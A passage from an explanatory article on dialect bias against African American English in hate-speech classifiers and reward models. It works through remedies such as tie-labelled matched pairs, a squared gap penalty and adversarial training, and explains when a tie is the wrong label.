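A model may still penalize a dialect when its training labels are good. Sap and colleagues' 2019 study also trained classifiers on the two tweet collections. Among tweets not labelled offensive, the first classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. Among tweets not labelled abusive, the second wrongly flagged 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive. The classifiers therefore associated AAE with offence more strongly than the labels did. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* points out that a model can learn such an association even from perfect labels if AAE and abuse often occur together in the data.

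A direct remedy is to add matched pairs to the training data and label them as ties. For a tie, the loss treats each response as having won half the time:

loss = -½ × ln(P) - ½ × ln(1-P)

P is the reward model's probability that the SAE response wins. The loss is lowest when P is one half, which requires equal scores. If the SAE answer about deserts scores 1 higher than the AAE answer, the loss is 0.81, and training narrows the gap until the loss reaches its minimum of 0.69.

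The ties should replace the raters' labels on such pairs. If the labels favour SAE 70% of the time, adding an equal number of ties would only reduce that preference to 60%, as would hiring neutral raters for half of the work.

A developer can instead keep the raters' labels and add a penalty on the gap itself:

penalty = λ × (score of SAE version - score of AAE version)²

Both scores must be for the same prompt, so that the prompt's constant cancels. The number λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. Suppose raters choose SAE in 70% of matched pairs, and the developer adds the penalty to the average loss on those pairs. The gap w then settles where the pull of the labels balances the pull of the penalty:

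P - 0.7 + 2λw = 0, where P = 1/(1+exp(-w))

| λ | Reward gap | Odds factor, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | about 4,800 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | about 90 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | about 5 |
| 1 | 0.09 | about 2.4 |

The penalty shrinks the gap but doesn't close it, and tuning magnifies what is left, so even with λ at 1, the policy's odds of writing SAE more than double. Tie labels alone would in theory close the gap, so they are better when the developer is confident that the two versions are equal. The penalty suits cases where the raters' preference may be partly legitimate. These figures are calculated, and none of the studies cited here tested either remedy on a reward model's dialect penalty.

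Neither remedy would make an assistant start writing AAE, because equal rewards leave the policy's initial odds of using it unchanged. Ties in direct preference optimization have the same effect. A developer who wants the assistant to write AAE on request needs preference pairs in which the AAE response is preferred because the user asked for AAE, or a method that acts on the finished model, such as activation steering.

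If a program writes the AAE versions in the pairs and spells "turn" as "tun", ties will teach the reward model to accept bad spelling. If every pair contains habitual "be", the model may learn to accept that one feature and keep penalizing negative concord. AAE speakers should write or check the pairs, which should cover many features and subjects. It would also help to include pairs that differ in content, such as a correct AAE answer and an incorrect SAE one, so the model still learns to tell good answers from bad.

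*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* takes a more drastic approach, called adversarial training. It trains a classifier to detect hate speech while making it hard for a second model to tell from the classifier's internal activity whether a tweet is in AAE. The method needs no matched pairs, because a program can estimate each tweet's dialect. Hiding dialect makes sense for a hate-speech filter, which doesn't need dialect information, but a reward model must be able to detect AAE to reward it when a user asks for it.

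### When a tie is the wrong label

Some pairs that look matched differ in meaning. "My landlord be cutting the heat off" means that this happens repeatedly, but the SAE version "My landlord is cutting the heat off" could describe a single occasion. Labeling this pair a tie would train the reward model to treat the two as interchangeable. The correct SAE version is "My landlord keeps cutting the heat off". Automatic conversion can also change the meaning, as it did in some of Mire and colleagues' test items.

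In other pairs, both versions have the same meaning but only one is in the dialect the request calls for. A user who asks for a cover letter in standard English should get one, and a student who asks how SAE forms a negative sentence should get an example in SAE. Song lyrics for an AAE-speaking character should be in AAE. If a developer labelled these pairs as ties, the reward model would learn to disregard what users ask for, which is a worse fault than a mild preference for SAE.

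A difference in clarity can also be real. An assistant explaining a medicine to the general public has good reason to avoid habitual "be". An AAE speaker would understand "Take it if your head be hurting" to refer to repeated headaches, but other readers could miss this. Raters should prefer the SAE version for a general audience, though the AAE version might better serve an AAE speaker who asked for AAE.

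Before labelling a pair as a tie, a developer should therefore have AAE speakers confirm that both versions mean the same thing, and should check that the prompt does not call for a particular variety of English. Pairs whose meanings differ need rewriting. If the only problem is that the prompt calls for one variety, the pair can stay in the training data with a preference label, because the reward model learns from such pairs when form should affect the score.
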